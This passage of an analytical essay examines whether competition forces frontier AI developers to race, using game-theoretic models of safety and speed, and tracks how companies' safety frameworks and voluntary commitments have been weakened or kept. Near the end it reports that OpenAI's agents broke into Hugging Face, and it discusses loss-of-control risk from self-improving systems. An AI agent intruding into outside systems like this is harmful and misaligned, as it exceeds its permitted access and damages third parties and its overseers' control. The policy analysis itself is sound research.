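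This last suspicion deserves some weight, because a limit that froze everyone in place would suit whoever was ahead, and it is comfortable for a company to believe that it can't stop on its own. But the signatories also included senior people at Meta, which was trying to catch up, and four days earlier OpenAI had signed a letter defending openly downloadable models. The statement is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure leaves them no choice, since that depends on how rivals would respond if one company slowed down.

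### What steering could mean

Steering a technology can mean choosing its direction, setting its speed, distributing its gains, or being able to stop it. With AI, these powers mostly belong to different people.

Developers have most of the power over the direction of AI. Zuckerberg says that Meta is building personal assistants for everyone and that most of its rivals are building AI for companies and governments. He has an obvious reason to describe his rivals this way, but Meta's strategy shows that developers have some choice in what they build. Governments also have some influence, since they fund research, support national companies and can set conditions for using AI in public services. The unpredictability Kim describes limits the control that developers and governments have, because a developer can choose what to aim for without knowing what else the model will be able to do.

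Each developer sets its own speed under pressure from the others, and nobody sets the overall pace. Zuckerberg, the statement's best-known critic, agrees with its signatories about this pressure but disagrees about what to do next. In his August essay, he writes that competitors copy innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He also thinks that once AI systems can improve themselves, any developer that doesn't let its system direct substantial compute to this work will fall behind.

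The gains are easier for governments to influence. Companies decide prices and access, and Meta promises free versions of its future products for billions of people and an auction that would give paying customers the lowest possible price for computing power. Governments don't need to rely on these promises, because they can tax AI profits and support people who lose their jobs without waiting for an international agreement. This is harder for countries with no frontier developers to tax. Bremmer and Suleyman expected most countries' access to advanced AI to depend on their relations with a few rich companies and states.

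No single actor can halt all AI development, though many can halt part of it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved, and by late September it had paused training for a second time since July. The US government can also stop a model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials reviewed its capabilities. Bremmer and Suleyman expected Washington to have less power than this. But Nolan describes these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency, and neither they nor OpenAI's pauses applied to every developer at once. Developers also can't take back copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

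### Does "nobody" let the decision-makers off?

One objection to the argument is that it understates how much control powerful people have. Zuckerberg writes that the chief executives of all frontier developers have "extensive authority over model releases". He says Meta is now giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review each release against them, and he urges other companies to do something similar. If he is right about the chief executives' current authority, a handful of identifiable people decide when the most capable models reach the public.

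Politicians have also made decisive choices, including some that leave AI development without a coordinator. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump said that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI, and he has called AI safety risks a hoax. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Trump said in China that his country opposes "anything to control" the technology. The United States is one of the two most important governments on this issue, and by refusing an agreement in advance it is partly responsible for the lack of one.

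Someone defending the argument could reply that these people steer only their own organisations, and that competition would push any replacement towards similar choices. That may be true of the pace, but it doesn't explain everything else they do. Competition doesn't require a president to dismiss the risks, for example. A chief executive shouldn't be blamed for the speed of the whole industry, but can fairly be asked why they released a particular model before anyone had finished testing it.

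The small number of developers also matters. Bostrom distinguishes between dangers that come from a few powerful actors and dangers like global warming, to which huge numbers of people each contribute a little. One person who stops driving has almost no effect on the climate, but a leading AI developer that slows down noticeably reduces competition, and its leaders can talk directly to the others. By the end of July 2026, according to Huxiu, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all publicly supported having some way to slow the industry down. Their shared support didn't create a mechanism for doing so, but it left them with less excuse for not starting to design one.

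### Should anyone steer?

Others think nobody should steer AI development. Zuckerberg argues that no small group of experts can correctly decide what superintelligence is for, because people disagree about what a good life is. He points out that major inventions have often come from outsiders, such as the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop. He wants to give everyone powerful AI and let people check one another. In his example, a superintelligent lawyer would let one person win even bad cases if nobody else had one, but courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone did. He adds that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign developers get ahead.

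This is a serious argument against putting one institution in charge of what AI is for, but *Pacing the Frontier* didn't propose that. A shared limit on speed would leave companies free to decide what to build and customers free to decide how to use it. It would still give power to whoever operated it, and the US government's opaque handling of recent models is some reason to worry. Bostrom's more drastic remedies are more worrying still. He thinks a general defence against the most extreme dangers would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

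The lawyer example works because one side's lawyer can cancel out the other's, but not every capability can be countered this way. Bostrom imagines a technology with which five moderately skilled people could spend a year making a germ that would kill billions after a single release. It wouldn't help much if millions of well-meaning people had the same technology. Zuckerberg acknowledges that biological risk has few precedents. He would limit access to dangerous materials, speed up the development of cures, and change strategy if harmful cases began to appear. This trial-and-error approach works well when the first errors are small enough to learn from.

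Undirected development might also produce the concentration of power Zuckerberg fears. He considers a self-improving system that gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity, and so outweighs everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough compute to compete in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. But an open race does not guarantee that several companies will reach this point together, or that they will keep most of their compute for people's goals if doing otherwise would put them ahead. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment", and called on governments to bring about a pause, which is much more than the employees requested.

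Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, make a more restrained case for dispersed development in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. That pace would give society time to notice and correct problems. They would rather make institutions resilient than restrict AI to a few trusted companies, which they worry would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

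Most larger American companies weren't using AI in August 2026, although the share using it was rising quickly. But slow adoption by banks and hospitals doesn't protect anyone from what happens inside an AI developer. OpenAI never intended to release the more capable model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so slow adoption by customers made no difference. Recursive self-improvement would also take place mostly inside developers, which could adopt their own inventions very quickly.

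Zuckerberg concedes that developers should coordinate and adjust if a self-improving system shows any sign of harmful behaviour, which narrows his disagreement with the signatories. To do that, developers would need a way to learn about warning signs in one another's systems, and some assurance that if one company slowed down, others would too. Those are among the tools that his chief scientist and more than a thousand others had asked the US government to help develop.

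## Does competition force frontier developers to go faster than they want?

*Pacing the Frontier* says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company can be under pressure and still have a choice. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps to distinguish being under pressure from having no choice.

### Two games that are easy to confuse

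Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race towards an AI system far more capable than people, or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one builds the system and it works as intended, that developer gains 10 and the other loses 10. If the system escapes control, both lose 90. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. This set-up follows *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's essay on the forum LessWrong. The table gives one developer's average payoff at two levels of risk.

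| What the developers do | Payoff if the risk of catastrophe is 5% | Payoff if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| It holds back, its rival races | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk, the two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing earns 5 instead of 0. If the rival races, racing loses 4.5 instead of 14. So each developer races whatever it expects of the other, and both end up with −4.5 when they could have had 0. Promises to hold back don't help, because even a developer that completely trusts its rival gains by breaking its own promise. If they play only once, they will hold back only if the payoffs change. A law that fined each developer 10 for racing would be enough, because holding back would then be better whatever the rival did.

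At a 20% risk, the developers are in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. A developer whose rival holds back now prefers to hold back too, because winning isn't worth the danger. But if the rival races, the danger exists anyway, and the developer may as well try to win. The game therefore has two equilibria, or outcomes that neither developer can improve on by changing course alone: both hold back, or both race. Both developers prefer the first, and to reach it each only needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

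Developers may need a lot of assurance that their rivals will hold back, though. With these numbers, a developer should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will too. If the risk were 12%, this would still be an assurance game, but the developer would have to be more than 81% sure.

One game turns into the other at a 10% risk of catastrophe here, because catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the two were equally large, the switch would come at 50%, and if catastrophe were 99 times as bad, at 1%. Surprisingly, how bad it is to lose doesn't affect the switching point, even though "we can't let them get there first" is probably the most common argument for racing. It does make misplaced trust more harmful. If the harm from losing were 20 instead of 10, a developer facing a 20% risk would need to be 55% sure that its rival would hold back.

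In the prisoner's dilemma, developers acting alone will race, and only someone who can change their payoffs can prevent it. In the assurance game, racing and joint restraint are both possible results, and developers who race could have reached joint restraint by reassuring each other. A developer that thinks the risk is negligible, and wouldn't much mind losing, may prefer an open race to joint restraint, in which case competition isn't forcing it to race.

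It is hard to tell from what chief executives say whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their preference for a joint pause doesn't settle the matter, because people in either game would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Amodei's wish for enforcement hints at a prisoner's dilemma, since in an assurance game each side mainly needs to know what the other is doing.

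Developers may also disagree about the risk. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, while other chief executives decline to give a number. If one developer believes the risk is 5% and the rest believe it is 20%, the optimist races and the others race in response. Polborn (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the most reckless player alone determines how much risk-taking is stable.

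### The curse of too much information

The example above holds the danger fixed, but haste may also make AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents what is probably the first formal model of this. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster.

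Two numbers describe the teams' situation. When the first, μ, is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The second, "enmity" (e), ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival succeeding, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If there are n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and the gain from winning is its safety level, s, multiplied by e. In exchange, it accepts a little more danger in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

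s = μ / (e × n)

If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each gives less weight to the danger it would create by winning.

Disaster becomes more likely when every team can see the others' capabilities. The second-placed team is tempted to cut safety to catch up, and the leader cuts its own safety to stay in front, keeping only as much as its lead allows. With μ and e still at 1, the chance of disaster rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

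In this model, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and the best of many teams is rarely weak. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Halving it cuts the risk for two teams from 67% to 42% when they know both teams' capabilities, and from 50% to zero when they know neither.

The teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what a rival does afterwards, so they can't reward restraint. This affects the result about information.

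### From compute to catastrophe

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, directly models the speed of three developers during a "takeoff period". The period begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each developer has a stock of compute, K, which doubles every six months. The developer allocates shares of K to capability research (x), safety research (s) and serving customers (i), so that x + s + i = 1. At full speed, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

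Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. Its speed is

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K)

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by AI of capability F, and it grows tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the speed. A developer that halves its research share takes 22 months to finish instead of 18. The delay is this small partly because of the square root and partly because the developer has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

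The danger at any moment, or hazard, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The h term is the danger of having a system of that capability at all, which builds up for as long as the system exists. The k term is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with speed. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. One year of safety research at the usual 5% share cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. The total hazard over the whole takeoff is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

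With delay, developers therefore know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer living with dangerous systems. Gan's "value of a month" is the net effect, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. In this model, if nobody learned anything from safety research, the value would be negative, and even developers acting together would have no reason to slow down.

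### Why each developer keeps racing

At full speed, the value of a month is 8.3%, so another month of delay would lower H by 0.083. That delay would be well worth it for the industry as a whole, because if all three developers slowed down together, none would lose its place, and the only cost would be waiting longer for their profits, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. A common rule that maximised the developers' joint profits would therefore slow them down until another month was worth only 0.25%.

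A developer deciding alone also loses 0.25% by waiting a month. It loses about another 2.5% because arriving later lowers its chance of winning the main commercial prize, which makes up half of the industry's final value. (A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.) In return, it removes only the danger from its own systems, which is a third of the total. So it will accept a month's delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold for a common rule.

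| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule comes partly from the prize for speed and partly from the externality that each developer ignores the danger it creates for the others. The prize accounts for 91% of the gap if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan removes the externality first, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates in effect triples the weight of everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

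### More rivals, open research and one firm's restraint

In Gan's model, adding competitors makes the race faster and more dangerous. Two developers put 11% of their compute into capability research and take about 28 months to finish, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four developers put all the compute that safety research doesn't use into capability research and finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer adds its own danger, individual developers may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

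Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed. Once there are enough firms, they race even though each expects to lose on average if anyone builds the technology. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris 2026). Economists don't all agree that more competitors are worse, and in Polborn's earlier model, extra players reduce recklessness.

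The number of firms also affects which policies help. Giving each firm more resources makes a catastrophe more likely in a crowded industry, but in a concentrated one it can make development both faster and safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Restricting compute in a concentrated industry could therefore backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in reducing the number of competitors while giving each more support, or in a cautious public project that private firms would have less reason to outrun. But having fewer developers would concentrate power, which is one of the main objections to steering AI at all.

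In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the same pace as under a common rule. None could get ahead, so none would gain by going faster. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems, so each would have to take into account all the danger it added. Gan admits that real releases fall well short of this. They arrive late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic ones publish. Releasing a finished AI model for download is also quite different from publishing the research behind the next one. Gan's model covers the risk of losing control over AI, but not the harm that malicious people could do with published findings.

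Restraint by one developer achieves much less than the common rule. If a single developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible commitments, because in their model rivals slow down too and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what developers earn without it, a little restraint by one can make the others speed up.

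Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary safety-audit agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord lets each developer choose its own speed, so the race continues in the model. Audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. But if every developer devoted 25% of its compute to safety, racing developers would respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% for the same safety share under a common rule. The finding that the Accord leaves speed unchanged is nearly an assumption, because the Accord changes none of the quantities that determine speed in the model, but it is still a useful warning against expecting safety audits to slow developers down.

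### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as illustrations. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing developers would spend exactly half their compute on capability research. The model therefore can't show that competition produces an 18-month race, because Gan built that race into it. It does show how strong the reward for arriving first would have to be. If a month of delay is worth 8.3%, impatience and the externality together explain only 0.75%, and something else has to explain the rest.

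The results depend heavily on that reward, which nobody has measured. If a head start mattered half as much, racing developers would spend 8% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would spend 95%. The results also depend on the assumed danger. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the prize accounts for less than half of the gap on average.

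The fit fails for some plausible inputs. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes developers settle on a 50% research share. The risk per month is then so high that getting through the takeoff quickly can be safer than prolonging it, and a developer whose rivals chose 50% would do better by either almost stopping or going at full speed. The fit also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.

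These cases are plausible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch run from 9 to 18 months, and surveys of AI researchers give median chances of catastrophe of 5 to 10% (though these don't assume a full-speed takeoff). But the incentive to race remains even where the fit fails. If the strength of competition stays at its original value, developers facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race even harder.

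The direction of Gan's result is much more believable than its size, and the 69-month figure deserves the most caution. It is the pace that would maximise the developers' joint profits at the end of the takeoff. Those profits leave out the developers' income before then, the benefits to their customers, which would favour a faster pace, and the harm to everybody else, which would favour a slower one. The rule also requires developers to cut capability research to less than a thousandth of their compute, which is nearly a halt.

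### Restraint without a regulator

Gan's developers choose one research share and keep it throughout, whereas real companies can watch one another and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the leading firm is above the threshold.

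A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, while its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The firms' behaviour then depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cut-offs:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Each firm does better by racing, even if its rival races too.
- Between that level and (1 − g) × α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
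- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing is an equilibrium and an all-out race is not. A firm would now gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, where the danger is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down against a rival that will race regardless earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. That small loss is enough to keep the race going. This is the assurance game again, except that firms can now enforce restraint themselves, each pacing as long as the other does and racing if the other stops pacing.

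Patience and faster progress in safety make pacing easier to sustain, while starting late makes it harder. If safety has already fallen far behind, even a leader that would otherwise have paced keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. An agreement that was possible early in a race may therefore become impossible later, even if no one's preferences change.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay hidden for a time before release, so that rivals cannot respond to them immediately. A firm that secretly stops pacing gains a lead of (1 − g) months of full-speed progress for every month it stays hidden. With g = ½, six months of secrecy gives it a three-month lead, which is permanent by the time its rival reacts. At moderate levels of danger, firms can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is low, they cannot sustain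 pacing however open they are, and when it is high enough, they can pace despite long delays. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing access inside a developer, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that the other might be a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two sensible firms almost never race forever. At moderate levels of trust, more transparency can initially do harm, because a firm that can soon see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival stop first. This problem goes away once detection is fast enough.

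This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information always adds to the danger, but they consider information about who is ahead, given to teams that can't react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh mostly consider information about who has slowed down, given to firms that can react. A published ranking of companies' capabilities might therefore make a race more dangerous, while a reliable report that a rival has stopped training might make it less so. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since an evaluator who can confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace will also learn how far it has got.

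*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to Armstrong and colleagues. In the experiment, pairs of anonymous participants played rival companies for about ten rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development in each round. Participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often, as one would expect if knowing who is ahead makes a race more dangerous. The result is only weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake, because it comes from a short game between strangers.

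### Too fast even without a race

Firms may go too fast even if nobody is trying to finish first. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how an economy adopts a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might be disastrous. Some industries that adopt it won't be able to switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely, so waiting is valuable. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, half of the industries using it would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce.

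If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, society does best to spread adoption over about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the technology's potential for harm grows along with its power. But when an industry's damage would be smaller than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

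Even without pressure from rivals, firms in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. So abolishing the prize for arriving first wouldn't make private decisions match the public interest. The same effect appears on a small scale in Gan's figures, where developers still go faster than the common rule when speed wins no prize. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use industry by industry, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until people know more.

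The argument for patience assumes that society can learn about AI's dangers without using it much. If society learns mostly by using AI, it learns less by waiting, and some early experiments become worthwhile. The 40 and 60 years also refer to how fast banks and hospitals should adopt AI, not how long developers should take to build it.

### When racing would be inevitable

The models support much of what developers say about themselves. A chief executive can sincerely want a slower pace and believe the danger is serious, yet still do best by racing. This happens in the prisoner's dilemma, in the bad equilibrium of the assurance game and in Gan's race between three developers.

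But each of these results changes if the incentives change. A fine ends the prisoner's dilemma. Making a head start half as valuable lengthens the race in Gan's model from 18 months to 29. Faster detection lets the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves without a regulator. Developers could make some of these changes themselves, for example by letting outsiders see their unreleased models, while a binding rule would need a government. The race was inevitable only if nobody could realistically have made any of these changes, and the equations can't show that.

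Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that a firm caught in a race has a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone, because they relieve the pressure to cut corners. A developer that is racing against its will should therefore welcome a common rule, even a fairly burdensome one. Support for a rule is less informative than opposition, because it can also come from a market leader that wants to keep its rivals down. A developer that fights a rule that would slow all its competitors equally either thinks the rule is a bad one or is already going about as fast as it wants to.

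## What have companies done when safety cost them ground?

If competition left frontier developers no choice, they would drop any precaution that let a rival get ahead. Many precautions don't test this prediction, because they cost little or even help sales. A bank wants an AI agent that follows instructions, so a company that trains one pleases its customers as well as protecting the public. The useful cases are ones where a company expected caution to slow it down, reduce its revenue or put it behind its rivals.

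### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' stated plans for catastrophic risk are mostly voluntary commitments, public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken. OpenAI sets out its commitments in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic does so in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2025 and 2026, both companies rewrote these documents so that some promises depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI moved first, in April 2025, when the second version of its framework allowed it to relax a safeguard if another developer released a system with the same dangerous capability and weaker protections. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards would then achieve less, because the other system would endanger the world whatever OpenAI did. It would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These are real limits,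 but the least careful developer can still lower everyone else's standards.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 of the policy, of 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would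 lose its ability to do safety research.

But the policy also concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to be unable to keep it, before competition had tested it. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost, but it was worried about the stricter levels to come. One of its examples would be an obstacle even for a company with no rivals. The think tank RAND judges that security against the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and would probably take help from national security agencies.

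Anthropic replaced the old promise with two conditional promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and can't make that case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't commit to it.

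The second promise resembles the strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back as long as the other does. That strategy needs reliable information about the other firm, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, says that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them. So the old promise was less binding than it sounded. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or cancelled pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that some of the four companies cite their competitors.

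Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, rejects competition as an excuse. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he says in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). He argues that the companies spent years stalling broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law. Anthropic says it has long argued for well-considered regulation, so his criticism may apply more to some companies than to others.

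### Which way the frameworks have moved

Rival clauses are the most visible changes to the frameworks, but there are many smaller ones. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If each of these counted as a strengthening, that 75% would fall to just under half.

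| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version to second (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Some of the changes that weakened companies' safety policies are easy to miss. Google DeepMind used to set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version drops the number and dates and refers only to "historical rates", though the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI replaced its promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a clause about outside testing that it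 may use at its discretion. It didn't mention this in any of the twelve items in its list of changes.

Where companies published an account of a revision, Zhu checked whether readers could learn from it which commitments had changed and how. They couldn't for 64% of the changes, although in about half of those cases the account mentioned the general subject. The share was higher for weakenings (70%) than for strengthenings (52%). Companies may be prouder of what they add than of what they loosen, and Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything.

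A trivial change adds as much to these counts as the loss of a promise to pause, and the counts don't show why a company made a change. Competition isn't the only possible reason. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic extended the interval between some of its full evaluations from three months to six because frequent testing was crowding out better testing. Zhu also relied on Claude language models for much of the coding, and Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the companies in the study. No second person coded the changes independently.

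A smaller revision shows how hard it can be to judge motives. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said these dangers come mainly from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, so a few employees capable of theft add little risk. That may well be right, but Anthropic eased the standard in the same month it first put it into effect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that no outside body could demand a justification or impose any consequence.

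*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Tommy Shaffer Shane and Jess Whittlestone for the growing concern that developers are weakening their commitments under competitive pressure. The reported changes include quietly raising the thresholds at which safeguards apply, releasing models without published safety evaluations, and switching off safeguards between model generations. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies, similarly finds that companies seem to set aside their promises when these conflict with releasing a model.

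Bollinger and colleagues conclude that these lapses are a structural consequence of competition and not "a failure of individual corporate ethics". A list of lapses can't establish that on its own, because careless companies would lapse in the same ways. Establishing it would require comparing companies, or comparing promises that differ in how much keeping them weakens a company's competitive position.

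### The promises that companies kept

AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had kept them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed a year later than most.

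Companies scored highest, 92% on average, for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can tell where they came from, but many met that promise automatically because they make no audio or visual models. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security, and most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also can't tell which companies changed their conduct because of a promise.

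The six highest scorers in the ranking were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which include the leading American competitors in the race. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The difference may be due to resources and scrutiny, since bigger companies have more staff to write safety documents and more journalists reading them. Still, these six kept, or at least documented, more of their promises than companies further from the frontier, which doesn't fit the simple view that more competition means less safety.

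### After the Hugging Face break-in

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which put a different kind of pressure on developers by making the danger of haste visible. Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if its own agents had done it.

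OpenAI responded with both restraint and an apparent retreat. It deactivated the model involved. In early August, it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what it calls a critical threshold. By late September, it had paused training twice. It took these steps while its competitors were free to carry on.

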